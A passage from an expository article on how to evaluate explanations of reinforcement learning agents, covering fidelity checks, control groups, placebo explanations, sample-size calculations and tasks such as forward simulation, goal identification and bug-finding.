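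The graph describes how actions affect the game, and the network that chose the action may have used none of it, even though the explanation sounds like the agent's reasoning. If the soldier went north because of a quirk in its training that had nothing to do with farmers, the graph would still supply a chain in which going north brings the soldier closer to a farmer and keeps the farmer alive. The explanations also can't include any cause that the researchers left out of the graph. Madumal and colleagues acknowledge that needing a graph in advance is a weakness, but they argue that the directions of the arrows are much easier to specify than a full model of the game and can be tested against data.

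*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* uses a picture to answer a "why not" question. A world model is a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The agent in that study already learned one as part of its training. The researchers added a reverse world model, trained on the same experience in reverse order, to predict the previous state.

Suppose the agent is making coffee and walks past the milk. The person says which action they expected. The forward model predicts what that action would have led to, and the reverse model works backwards from that outcome to a state in which the agent would have taken the expected action. The person sees a generated image of this state beside a picture of the real situation. If the milk is in a different place in the two images, its position is probably why the agent walked past it.

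The generated state is only one state that might have led to the expected action, and some of the differences between the images may be irrelevant. The generated image also depends on the agent's training. The researchers deliberately trained each agent in an unchanging environment, so the reverse model had only one layout to reproduce when they later moved, blocked or removed an object. An agent trained in a thousand different kitchens would have no standard layout, and it is less clear what the image would show.

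Alabdulkarim and colleagues also train models alongside the policy, one for each source of reward or penalty. Each model estimates how much influence its source has at a given state and action. Software then compares the agent's route with the one the person expected and reports which influences were stronger on each. In the resulting explanation, the robot near the stairs says that it fears falling. The comparison can support a claim that the stairs are close to the expected route, but the wording about fear comes from the sentence template.

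### A decision tree in a language model's words

The most indirect method has three stages and needs only a record of what the agent saw and did. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* applies this method to a simulated search and rescue, in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims.

First, software fits a decision tree that imitates the agent. The fitting algorithm, DAgger, collects states from the tree's own attempts to play as well as from the agent's play. Without those extra states, a small mistake could take the tree into situations missing from its training data, where it would make bigger mistakes. Next, to explain an action, the software follows the tree from the top and lists the tests along that path, such as whether a room is unexplored or contains rubble. Finally, it gives the path, a description of the task and some worked examples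 to a large language model, which writes the explanation.

The path helps most when an action is ambiguous. An engineer who goes east might be looking for unexplored rooms or heading for rubble. If the path contains only tests for unexplored rooms, the language model can infer that the engineer is searching and will ignore rubble for now.

An explanation made in this way can be wrong because the tree misrepresents the agent or because the language model misrepresents the tree. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations* concedes that the explanation is not guaranteed to match the agent's actual decision process, but argues that it only has to be faithful enough to be useful, much as people predict their pets' behaviour from a rough idea of what the animals want. This argument is reasonable if the purpose is to predict the agent's next move, but less convincing if someone wants to know whether the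 agent will be safe in a situation that is new to both the agent and the tree.

*Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version of the method that also let people ask follow-up questions, such as what the agent would have done if a room had contained rubble. The answers come from the language model, so to check one, researchers would have to put the agent in that situation and watch what it does.

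### Checking fidelity before recruiting

If participants misunderstand an agent after reading false explanations, researchers learn little about whether good explanations would have helped. Researchers can first check whether the explanations are true in several ways, and the right check depends on the explanation method.

For a second model, the basic check is how often it agrees with the agent:

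agreement = (test states in which both choose the same action) ÷ (all test states)

The test states should be held out, meaning that they weren't used to fit the model. Madumal and colleagues ran a similar check, using their fitted equations to predict the agent's actions. With the simplest type of equation, the predictions were right 95% of the time in StarCraft II but only 57% of the time in BipedalWalker, in which the agent controls a walking robot. The walker's actions are continuous amounts of force rather than choices from a short list, and the method couldn't handle these accurately. Explanations based on the walker's equations would therefore be unsuitable to show participants.

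A high score is still weaker evidence than it looks. If an agent goes north 90% of the time, a model that always predicts north will be right 90% of the time. Different explanations can also predict the same actions. If every skeleton in the soldier's training came over the bridge, "go to the bridge" and "go to the skeleton" would predict the same actions until a skeleton arrived from somewhere else. The test therefore needs to include states in which the rival explanations predict different actions.

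The search and rescue work included states in which agents were searching but their current move would also have suited a rescue. A human expert marked 20 explanations for each type of situation. In these ambiguous states, explanations based on the tree's path identified the strategy 90% of the time. Explanations never identified it when the language model received sample records of the agent's behaviour instead of the path, or no information about its behaviour at all. They described the agents as trying to rescue people as soon as possible, presumably because a sensible person would do that.

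The expert could mark these explanations against the rules that the researchers had written for the agents. A neural network has no such written rules to check against, so a good score on scripted agents is encouraging but can't show that the method would be as accurate for a learned agent.

Researchers also need to count false statements in free-text explanations, such as a mention of rubble in a room that has none. Explanations based on the path had far fewer of these than the alternatives. Researchers can't leave this check to participants, because those in the user study couldn't reliably spot false statements. They also can't assume an explanation is accurate because it helps participants predict the agent's next action, since false statements didn't significantly affect how well participants did this.

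When the software takes an explanation directly from the decision process, checking that the explanation matches the decision is a weak test. The cooking agent's sentence will match the Manager's choice unless there is a bug. Researchers also need to check what the interface omits, what the template adds and how long the sentence remains true.

### A current choice is not a commitment

Suppose the Manager chooses to put an onion in the pot, and the screen displays "I'm going to place onion in pot". A tenth of a second later, the Manager checks the kitchen's state again and chooses to fetch a dish instead. The message accurately reported the decision when it appeared, but the Manager never puts the onion in the pot.

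Fernandes and Sardinha trace this problem to how the Manager works. It is model-free, so it reacts to what it currently observes and has no plan for the next few seconds. Its output is an intention that controls what the agent is doing now, but the agent need not finish what it starts. When a human teammate says "I'm going to get the onion", other people treat it almost as a promise and plan their own work around it. The Overcooked participant who saw the agent fail to do what it had said began to watch its movements instead of believing its messages.

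The timing of messages can make the mismatch worse. Each written message stayed on the screen for four seconds, and the agent could not issue another until six seconds had passed. If the Manager changed its decision just after a message appeared, the player could spend several seconds acting on outdated information. A shorter gap would allow quicker corrections, but it would bring back some of the frequent messages that overwhelmed people in the pilot.

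Before recruiting anyone, researchers could run the agent and count how often it finishes a subtask it has announced. If it finishes only half of them, "I'm going to" is the wrong phrase, even if it accurately reports the Manager's choice. "Right now I'm heading for the onions" would imply less commitment, but it would also be less useful to a player trying to divide up the work.

Fernandes and Sardinha would rather change the agent, by having the Manager commit to a subtask for longer than one timestep, so that the announcement describes something the agent is likely to do. This would make the agent less flexible. Once committed to delivering an onion, it may keep carrying it towards a pot that the player has just filled. They also suggest using agents that plan with a learned model, because these could at least describe what they expect to do next. Planning doesn't remove the problem entirely,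 though. The StarCraft agent in Dodge's study builds a new tree at every decision point, so the purchases it expects to make two waves from now may also change.

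## How should the experiment be set up so that its result can be credited to the explanations?

Even if the soldier's explanations have passed their fidelity checks and players who get them harvest more crops than players who don't, the cause may be an easier map, a better soldier or more experienced players rather than the explanations. Researchers have to rule out these other causes when they design the experiment, because they can seldom separate their effects afterwards.

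### The game and the agent

People learn a toy environment such as the farm quickly, and researchers can build any situation they want to ask about. But a result from a small grid may not hold in a game with thousands of objects. An established benchmark lets other teams repeat the test with their own methods, and Gyevnar and Towers want the field to adopt standard benchmarks to make results easier to compare. Researchers often alter a benchmark to suit their question, though. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* used a modified version of the game Crafter, in which the agent gathers ingredients and takes them to devices to complete a recipe, so its results are not directly comparable with results from the ordinary game.

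A real task is the most relevant, but participants may differ widely in how much they already know about it. Partly for this reason, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, replaced the chess puzzles of their earlier study with a task about Social Security, the US public pension. Participants had to choose the age at which people should start claiming it to get the highest total payout. Few participants knew much about this, the task was hard to learn without help, and the researchers could measure each error in years. The right answers came from an online calculator, so the study had a realistic task but no acting agent.

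Researchers can have participants watch the agent and play the game at separate stages, instead of choosing between a recording and a live agent. *State2Explanation* (2023) did this with Connect 4 and Lunar Lander. Participants practised, took a pre-test, watched a trained agent play with or without explanations, and then took a post-test. They played for themselves before and after watching, but couldn't influence the agent while they were learning from it.

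Researchers also have to decide how good the agent should be and where its mistakes come from. The soldier's natural mistakes are the ones players will face, but they may be too rare to study in a short session. If researchers plant wrong answers, as in the food experiments, they also have to invent explanations for them. With a working agent, it is better to damage something that feeds into its decisions and use the software to generate explanations for what the agent then does.

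### Crossing a strong agent with a weak one

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, did this with a simulated robot scout. On each of three missions, the participant and the robot searched eight buildings in a town. The robot scanned each building and declared it safe or dangerous. The participant then decided whether to spend about 30 seconds putting on protective gear. Entering a dangerous building without the gear was fatal, and the team had to search the whole town again.

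The strong robot was always right. The weak robot had a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen, but its other sensors and its decision-making worked normally. The software generated explanations from the robot's sensor readings, so the explanations could reveal the fault. For example, the weak robot might call a building safe while reporting that its microphone had picked up an unfriendly conversation.

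Each participant worked with only one version of the robot. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions in four of the groups.

| | No explanation | Sensor readings | Gain from explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robot | 71.9 | 87.0 | +15.1 |
| Strong robot | 93.4 | 93.0 | −0.4 |
| Gain from a better robot | +21.5 | +6.0 | |

The rows give the effect of the explanations with the robot held constant, and the columns give the effect of the robot with the explanations held constant. The interaction measures how much the effect of explanations depends on the robot:

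interaction = (87.0 − 71.9) − (93.0 − 93.4) = 15.5 percentage points

If Wang and colleagues had tested only the strong robot, they would have found no benefit from the explanations on this measure. If they had compared a weak robot that gave no explanations with a strong one that did, they would have found a gain of 21.1 points and might have credited it to the explanations, although the strong robot produced the same gain without them.

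Two more groups heard the robot's confidence as a percentage instead of its sensor readings, with similar results. People working with the strong robot were already right so often that explanations could help only a little. They completed 77.4% of missions when the robot gave no explanation and 91.7% when it reported its sensor readings. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but the groups had only 30 and 21 people, so explanations may well have helped with the strong robot too.

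Explanations do not always help people cope with a weak system. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026), 218 people saw the CVs of six job applicants and an AI system's score for each. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Explanations barely changed how people used the accurate scores, but people who got explanations stayed closer to the inaccurate ones. Perhaps the robot's sensor readings gave people evidence against its verdict, while the explanations of the scores mainly made them sound justified. Averaging over good and bad advice would have hidden the most useful finding in either study.

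### What the comparison group sees

The robot still gave the "no explanation" group its verdict on each building, which was sensible because a silent robot would have given them nothing to act on. "No explanation" can therefore mean several things. The table shows the main options for a soldier whose real explanation is "I am going north because a skeleton is closing in on the farmer."

| Comparison | What players get | What a difference would show | Main weakness |
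|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | The soldier moves in silence | Adding the explanations helps | The benefit may come from any message at all |
| Action only | "I am going north." | Giving the reason helps | The messages differ in length |
| Placebo | "I am going north because it is the best move." | The content of the reason helps | An empty reason may annoy or distract people |
| Human-written | A reason written by someone who knows the policy | How far the method falls short of a person | The writer may misjudge the policy |
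| Rival method | For example, a saliency map | Which method works better | Both methods may be useless |

According to *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018), most studies use a control group that gets no explanations. This is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to add explanations to a product, but it doesn't show why explanations help. Players may pay more attention to a soldier that sends messages, or they may benefit from the words "I am going north" and ignore the rest of the message.

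Including a control group that sees the agent's actions without explanations removes some of the doubt about whether the explanations caused the result. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, the group without explanations got a visual description of the agent's behaviour. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023), which used a simulated car on a highway, the control group saw summaries of the agent's behaviour but no explanations of individual actions.

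A placebo group goes further by giving people a reason that tells them nothing new. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) took the idea from a psychology experiment in which a researcher asked people at a library copier to let her or him go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed to a plain request, 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which they already knew. If the experiment had compared only the rush with the plain request, being in a rush would have seemed to be what persuaded people.

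With all three groups, researchers can split the total effect in two:

real − none = (real − placebo) + (placebo − none)

The first bracket is the effect of the content, and the second is the effect of receiving any explanation at all. These effects can be separated only if the placebo matches the real explanation in everything except content. Eiband and colleagues built a mock diet app in which users in the placebo group read that the app needed their details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The real explanations described what the algorithm would calculate, but most were also longer, and some included the system's degree of certainty. Any difference between the groups could therefore partly reflect length or apparent precision. The soldier's placebo should appear at the same moments and in the same place as the real message, and be about as long.

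Researchers could also build a placebo by showing a real explanation from a different moment in the game. This keeps the style and length almost the same, but the text may be false. A farmer who reads about a skeleton in the south when there isn't one could do worse than a farmer who reads nothing, which would make the real explanations look more helpful than they are.

Even an empty explanation can affect how people judge a system. In an image-classification experiment reported in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), explanations that made little sense to people led them to underestimate the system's accuracy. The choice of baseline can also matter. In the Social Security study, people who had received informative explanations made significantly smaller errors in the test than the placebo group (p = 0.0025), but not than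 the group with no explanations (p = 0.073). Reporting only the comparison with the placebo would therefore be misleading, although the informative group did earn larger bonuses than both other groups, and the bonuses depended on the same answers.

Human-written explanations can serve as an upper bound, as they did in the search and rescue study, but using them doesn't establish that software can produce explanations of that quality. Shymanski and colleagues wrote the informative explanations themselves in both of their studies, so their results concern the value of good explanations, whatever their source.

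Comparing explanations with rival methods is useful only if those methods had a fair chance of helping people. Alabdulkarim and colleagues compared their explanations with a heat map of the agent's values and with sentences stating that one path had an average value of 9.84 and another 9.66. Few people could learn much from those two numbers, so outperforming the sentences is weak evidence that the explanations are good.

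Researchers can compare versions of a single interface with different parts removed. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, one group saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, one saw both, and a control group saw only the agent's actions, their consequences and the score. This two-by-two design can show whether the two kinds of explanation help more together than separately.

An explanation may also contain facts that the comparison group doesn't have. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) studied written explanations of forecasts of a household's electricity use. The text mentioned the model's past accuracy and how much each input had influenced the forecast. To test whether the writing itself helped, they gave both sides of the main comparison these figures and only one side the text. Their judges were language models standing in for people,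 but the same precaution applies to human studies.

### When the explanations appear

In the Social Security study, participants saw explanations after each practice decision but none during the test, so the test measured what they had learned. Wang's robot explained itself just before each decision, so the experiment measured how well people used explanations as they worked. A method might do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

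Researchers also have to choose whether explanations appear automatically or on request. Showing them on request is closer to how people use many products, but the people who ask may be the most curious or the most confused. If they do better than those who never ask, the cause may be their curiosity rather than the explanations. Automatic explanations avoid this problem but interrupt people who don't want them.

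Both groups should read the same description of the system, because the description alone could influence them. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) tested this possibility with word puzzles. In one condition, participants believed that an AI was adapting the task to their bodily signals, although it wasn't. If only the explanation group reads that its soldier is "an advanced explainable AI", researchers can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of that description.

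### When participants change what the agent does

With a live agent, the researchers do not fully control what each person sees. A cautious farmer who stays beside the soldier may never see it cross the bridge, and so never read its reason for crossing, while a bold farmer who wanders off may read that message ten times. Both are in the explanation group, but they have seen different behaviour and read different explanations.

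This problem was especially strong in the robot study, where a participant who died had to search the town again and so heard more of the robot's reports. In the chess study by Shymanski and colleagues, players saw explanations only after incorrect moves, so weaker players saw more of them. If researchers had compared players who saw many explanations with players who saw few, explanations would have appeared to make people worse at chess.

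Random assignment still allows a fair comparison of the groups as wholes, but it doesn't show how the explanations helped, because the difference between the groups includes everything that followed from having the explanations available. Players may have understood the soldier better, or one early message may have persuaded them to stay close, which made the rest of the game easier whether or not they understood anything.

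It is safer to limit in advance how much the number of messages can differ between players, and to test everyone on the same material afterwards, than to compare only players who saw the same number of messages. The explanations may themselves have changed how many messages people saw, so that comparison can remove part of the real effect or create a false one.

- **Fixed starting states.** In *State2Explanation*, the Lunar Lander spacecraft began each of eight games from a random position with a random push, but every participant got the same eight combinations. The games still diverge once people start to play, but nobody gets an easier set.
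- **Logs of exposure.** The software should record each message, the state of the game when it appeared and how long it stayed on the screen. Researchers can then describe how unequal the exposure was and find out whether a message that seems to have failed ever appeared.
- **Shared test episodes.** After playing live, everyone watches the same recordings and answers the same questions about them. The questions should include situations that players in both groups are unlikely to have met.
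- **Matched recordings.** Each person in an extra group watches a recording of another player's session with the explanations removed. The two people see the same behaviour, although only one of them had any control over it.

Shared episodes are most useful alongside the live score. If players who get explanations harvest more crops but do no better on the shared questions, the explanations may have guided their actions without teaching them how the soldier works.

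### Who takes part, and how often

Online recruitment is quick, but it may not supply the intended users. Of the 140 people whose data Wang and colleagues analysed, one was on active military service and three had training in reconnaissance or search and rescue. This lack of relevant experience matters little if the question is whether an ordinary person can use the robot's reports, but it matters more if the army is deciding whether to deploy the robot.

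Self-reported expertise is a poor guide to ability. Shymanski and colleagues found no evidence that the chess players' descriptions of themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts matched their scores. A short pre-test, such as the one in *State2Explanation*, is a more useful measure. It also lets researchers compare how much each person improved, which removes some of the variation from prior skill.

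Participants can each get one kind of explanation (a between-subjects design) or all of them (a within-subjects design). *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* ran one study of each type because each design makes up for a weakness in the other. Between-subjects results vary more because the groups contain different people, and participants can't say which kind of explanation they prefer. Within-subjects results are more precise, but people may carry over what they learned. Once a player has worked out that the soldier protects farmers first, the researchers can't make the player forget it for the next condition. In the within-subjects study, each participant therefore saw several agents, each with a different, randomly assigned kind of explanation, though participants could still get better at the task itself.

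Participants need enough training to play properly and a reason to try. In the chess study's pilot, people earned a bonus only for puzzles they solved without an error, so they had little reason to think carefully after one mistake. The researchers changed the rule so that each mistake cost a fifth of a puzzle's bonus. They also kept everyone on the key information page for 45 seconds.

*Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used bonuses for correct answers along with attention checks, questions that anyone who reads them will get right. Researchers should decide in advance what happens to people who fail, apply the rule without looking at which group a person was in, and report how many people each group lost. If long explanations drive impatient people away, the remaining explanation group will be more patient on average than the control group. Wang and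 colleagues excluded 20 of their 160 participants for incomplete data. *Distal Explanations* discarded written answers that were gibberish or had fewer than three words.

### How many people

The number of participants needed depends on the size of the effect researchers want to detect. Effect size is often expressed as d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If harvests have a standard deviation of 10 crops, d = 0.5 means explanations add 5 crops on average.

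Power is the chance that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A common target is 80%. A two-sided 5% test means that if explanations had no effect, there would be a 5% chance of a significant difference in one direction or the other. For two groups of equal size,

people per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% test and 0.84 from the 80% power. With d = 0.5, this gives 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.25, or about 63. The exact answer is 64, because researchers also have to estimate the standard deviation from their data. The experiment therefore needs 128 people in all.

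| People per group | Chance of detecting d = 0.5 | Smallest effect detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 26% | d = 1.06 |
| 20 | 34% | d = 0.91 |
| 35 | 54% | d = 0.68 |
| 64 | 80% | d = 0.50 |

A study that splits 30 to 40 people into two groups is therefore likely to find only very large effects, such as almost everyone understanding one interface and almost nobody understanding another. It would miss a medium-sized improvement about two-thirds of the time or more. *World Models*, with about 35 people in each group, had roughly an even chance of detecting such an improvement. The Social Security study had 63 people in each of its three groups, almost the same number as in the calculation, although comparing three groups requires a few more people.

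Positive results from small samples can mislead too. With 20 people per group, a difference must be at least 0.64 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect is 0.5, every significant positive result will exaggerate it by more than a quarter. If the two groups have equal averages, the data are still compatible with a benefit or a harm of up to about 0.64 standard deviations.

A within-subjects study can detect smaller effects with the same 30 to 40 people. If participants' scores in the two conditions correlate at 0.5, 34 people are enough to detect d = 0.5. This makes the design attractive, provided that the first condition doesn't affect results in the second.

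Detecting interactions requires larger samples. Suppose explanations improve results by half a standard deviation with a weak soldier and do nothing with a strong one. Detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 126 people in each of the four groups, or roughly 500 in all. Wang and colleagues found an interaction with 18 to 31 people per group because the interaction was very large. Hunsicker and colleagues calculated before their study that they needed only 162 people to detect a small interaction, because each participant saw both accurate and inaccurate scores.

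### Fixing the analysis in advance

The more outcomes a study measures, the more likely it is to find a favourable result by chance. *World Models* listed separate hypotheses about accuracy, satisfaction, trust and mental effort. With four independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Researchers can reduce this risk by naming one main outcome or by using a stricter threshold for each test.

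Preregistering a study means publishing its hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. The researchers can still change their minds, but readers can see that they did. Hunsicker and colleagues preregistered the prediction that accuracy affects trust through the system's perceived competence. While writing the paper, they decided that violated expectations came first in the chain, and said so in a footnote. Readers can therefore treat that part of the analysis as more exploratory than the rest.

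A prediction that explanations will make no difference needs a different test from the usual one, because a small study can easily miss a real effect. Lukassen and colleagues defined a range of effects too small to matter and calculated the probability that the effect fell inside it. In one comparison, the ordinary test found no significant effect, but this probability was only 35%, so the result was inconclusive.

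### Understanding or copying

Even in a well-controlled experiment, a gain in test scores may not show understanding, because the explanation can contain the answer. Gyevnar and Towers give the example of asking people what the soldier will do next. If the explanation says "I am going north to protect the farmer", people can answer correctly by reading the first four words.

A small test in *LLM4Trust* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard this is to rule out. The paper examines whether large language models can judge how much one member of a network trusts another, given a map of who trusts whom. Twenty volunteers answered 12 such questions with and without a model's step-by-step reasoning. Their accuracy was 28.97% higher with the reasoning, and their confidence also rose. Wang, Sun and colleagues conclude that the reasoning improves people's decisions and understanding.

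The 28.97% increase is probably relative. Twenty people answering 12 questions each give 240 answers per condition, and no whole number of extra correct answers out of 240 equals 28.97 percentage points. A relative increase of that size could be, for example, a rise from 50% to about 64.5%.

According to the paper's appendix, the researchers hid the model's final answer so that participants would read carefully. This helps, but the reasoning can still give the answer away. In an example elsewhere in the paper, a model reasons that several links with a trust level of 0 suggest that the level in question leans towards 0, so deleting a final "0" would hide very little.

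Volunteers could gain about this much just by copying the model's answers. In the paper's main tests, the three models that supplied the reasoning were right about 67% of the time on the dataset the questions came from. If volunteers scored 50% on their own, copying could raise their accuracy by a third without teaching them anything about trust networks.

Each question also appeared twice in the same questionnaire, once with the reasoning and once without, so the order could have affected the results. People who saw the explained version first could have remembered their answer when they reached the unexplained one, which would make the explanations look less useful than they were. If the explained version came second, people had already thought about the problem, which would make the explanations look more useful. The appendix doesn't give the order, and the paper reports no significance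 test for the volunteers' results.

Three additions would separate the possibilities without much extra work. A group that saw only the model's answer would show whether the reasoning added anything. Questions where the model's reasoning led to a wrong answer would show whether people could catch the error, since anyone who was copying would get them wrong too. A final set of new questions, answered without help from the model, would show what people had learned.

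## Which tasks show that a person understands the agent?

Researchers can't see a person's mental model of an agent, so they have to infer it from what the person can do. Gyevnar and Towers argue that explanations need "actionability", defined as the ability to affect or change human behaviour. They choose measures of behaviour to suit both developers debugging an agent, who need to check that it works as intended or find out why it failed, and people working with an agent, who need to coordinate with it while it acts.

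A change in behaviour doesn't by itself show that a person understands the agent. If the soldier says it will guard the bridge and then wanders off, the farmer may trust the message, cross the bridge and run into the skeletons. Most of the measures therefore compare people's answers with a correct one or count what people achieve. Gyevnar and Towers caution that researchers can implement each measure in many ways, and that its value depends on the quality of the experiment. They would also keep questionnaires, partly to check whether people's confidence matches their accuracy.

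### Predicting the next action

The simplest test is forward simulation, in which a person picks the action they think the agent will take next in a given state. Researchers get the right answer by running the policy on that state. The test works in almost any environment, although an agent that chooses from a continuous range, such as steering angles, has too many possible actions to list. Researchers can also ask for the next several actions, or for the action the agent ranks lowest.

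People can do well on this test by knowing the agent's habits but not its reasons. Suppose the soldier goes north 60% of the time. A participant who always answers "north" will score 60%. A participant who scores 70% has closed only a quarter of the gap between that guess and a perfect score:

share of gap closed = (score − guessing score) ÷ (100 − guessing score) = (70 − 60) ÷ (100 − 60) = 25%

A score of 70% means something different on each of these tests:

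| Test | Guessing score | Share of gap closed by a score of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Next action, when 60% of the answers are "north" | 60% | 25% |
| True or false, evenly split | 50% | 40% |
| Four equally likely options | 25% | 60% |
| Next action, with five actions equally common | 20% | 62.5% |

The guessing score depends on which questions are in the test. Researchers can lower it by choosing states so that all five actions are equally common, but the test will then contain a larger share of unusual moments than ordinary play. Asking more questions makes a high score by luck less likely. If each participant's questions are drawn at random from play, about one in four of those who always answer "north" will score at least 70% on a 20-question test, but only about one in forty will on a 100-question test.

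The formula does not account for common sense. Someone who has never seen this soldier may assume that soldiers attack nearby enemies, and will often be right. Including a group that gets no explanations lets researchers measure how often such assumptions are right, which is one reason Gyevnar and Towers recommend it.

Agents often take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal. Gyevnar and Towers therefore doubt that explanations of single actions, or tests based on them, reveal much about an agent's wider strategy.

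### Explanations that contain the answer

When an explanation such as "I am going north" gives away the answer to the test, researchers call it answer leakage. Leakage makes the test score hard to interpret. Researchers could ban such explanations from the test, but a farmer playing alongside the soldier may want exactly this information. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) also makes the point that leakage doesn't make an explanation bad, in its case for models that explain their outputs in sentences.

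The paper proposes a correction for explanations that leak the model's output. An observer, called a simulator, first tries to predict the output from the explanation alone. If the prediction is correct, the explanation counts as leaking. Researchers then measure how much the explanations improve predictions in the leaking and non-leaking groups separately, and average the two gains.

Suppose 80 of the soldier's 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 35 percentage points, while the other 20 raise it by 5. The average gain is 29 points, but the adjusted gain is (35 + 5) ÷ 2 = 20. According to *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022), this adjustment can still fail when leakage is very frequent. For example, if 98 of the 100 explanations leaked, the remaining two would carry half the weight in the adjusted score.

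With agents, a simpler remedy is to test people without explanations, on new states, though they can still guess.

### Goals and sub-goals

Researchers can instead ask participants what the agent is trying to achieve. Gyevnar and Towers suggest training several soldiers with different reward functions: one to protect farmers, one only to kill skeletons, and one to die as soon as possible. Participants see one soldier and pick its goal from a list. The test is easy to mark and still works if the map changes, but researchers have to design the rewards and train all the agents.

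The wrong options need to be plausible. Hardly anyone who watches a soldier fight for its life will think it wants to die, so a list of three goals that includes dying offers only two plausible answers. As in a fidelity check, the test should include situations where the other two goals lead to different actions, such as when a skeleton runs away from the farm. A soldier whose goal is to protect farmers should let it go.

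The answer key can also be wrong, because it is based on the reward used in training and an agent may learn a different goal. If a soldier rewarded for protecting farmers has learned to hunt skeletons instead, a participant who correctly answers "hunting skeletons" will be marked wrong. Researchers should therefore check each agent's behaviour before treating its reward as its goal.

A sub-goal covers the next few actions, such as crossing the nearest bridge. Questions about sub-goals suit long games, and explanations can include the next move or the final goal without revealing the answer. However, researchers have no agreed way to identify an agent's true sub-goal and may have to label the states by hand, in which case a participant's score partly measures agreement with the researchers. The cooking agent from Fernandes and Sardinha's study would avoid this problem because its Manager selects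 an explicit subtask that researchers could use as the answer.

### What would make the agent act differently

In counterfactual simulation, participants might pick a change from a list (remove the nearest skeleton, remove the farther bridge, move the farmer) or edit the map themselves. Researchers can ask for a change that makes the agent take any different action, or one specific action. In Gyevnar and Towers's example, moving the farmer three tiles closer gives the soldier time to attack the nearest skeleton.

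This task is harder to pass just by knowing the soldier's habits, because participants need to know which parts of the state affect its behaviour. But a participant who can edit the map freely could delete every skeleton, which would change almost any soldier's behaviour. Researchers can prevent this by giving more credit for smaller changes. Checking whether a change works takes only one run of the policy, but finding the smallest one that works can take a lot of computation.

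Leakage is a particular problem here because some explanation methods produce counterfactuals. Once the screen has shown that the soldier would attack if the farmer were closer, the participant only has to repeat that.

### Finding the agent's faults

A debugging test can use real faults. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) had 65 people look for errors in the look-ahead tree of an agent playing a version of StarCraft II. The researchers searched the agent's predictions for things that were objectively wrong, such as a base whose health rose over time, which the rules don't allow. They chose ten of these bugs and exaggerated the ones that were too small to notice easily.

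Participants clicked on the part of the tree where they saw a problem and described it. For each bug, they could earn one point for the right location and one for a complete description, or half a point for a partial one. Two researchers separately scored a fifth of the answers, with 80.6% agreement, before dividing up the rest.

Two measures summarise the results:

recall = share of the real bugs that the participant reported

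precision = share of the participant's reports that were real bugs

Researchers need to measure both recall and precision. If 4 of the soldier's 20 moves are faulty, a participant who reports all 20 has 100% recall but 20% precision, while one who reports only one of the faulty moves has 100% precision but 25% recall. Khanna's task was hard by both measures. Even the more successful group averaged 23% recall and 18% precision.

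The scoring may partly explain the low precision. During the tutorial, the researchers told participants that anything they considered a problem was a problem, but only the ten bugs counted as correct, so a sensible complaint about the agent's strategy would have lowered a participant's precision. Finding some of the bugs also required more knowledge of the game than of the agent. For example, anyone who knows that a base can't regain health can spot a violation of that rule without knowing how the agent chooses its moves.

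### Pausing the game to ask questions

People working with an agent also need situation awareness. Following a model by Endsley, *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026) divides it into three levels: perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests all three by pausing the task, blanking the display and asking factual questions. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) calls it the most commonly used objective method.

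Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, used it with a robot that gathers materials in the game Minecraft while a human player builds a house. In their first study, 48 people watched three episodes of about ten minutes each. Every two minutes, the display went blank and they answered three questions at each level, for a total of 45 questions per episode and 135 in all.

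| Level | Example of what people had to answer |
|---|---|
| Perception | How many pieces of wood are in the shared chest? |
| Comprehension | Does the robot take account of whether the human is crafting? |
| Projection | What will the robot do next if the human repeats the current action? |

The raw scores for the three levels are not directly comparable. The comprehension questions were true or false, while many of the other questions had four options, so a guess was more likely to be right on comprehension. The researchers could also easily establish the correct answers to the comprehension questions, because they had written the robot's policy as small decision trees.

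Paleja and colleagues point out that the pauses can distract people, stress them and make failure more likely. They therefore measured awareness in people who were only watching, and recruited 30 others to build the house with the robot. This design avoided interrupting the teamwork, but it can't show whether the most aware people were also the best teammates.

Pauses can also change what people pay attention to. After one question about the wood in the chest, a participant may start counting wood, especially if they know the next pause is due in two minutes. Unpredictable pauses and a large pool of questions make such preparation less useful. Researchers also need separate questions about the agent and its surroundings, because a participant playing the farmer may know the soldier's plan but not notice the skeleton behind her. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* observes that a display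 might help people monitor a robot without making them more aware of what is around it.

### Describing how the agent works

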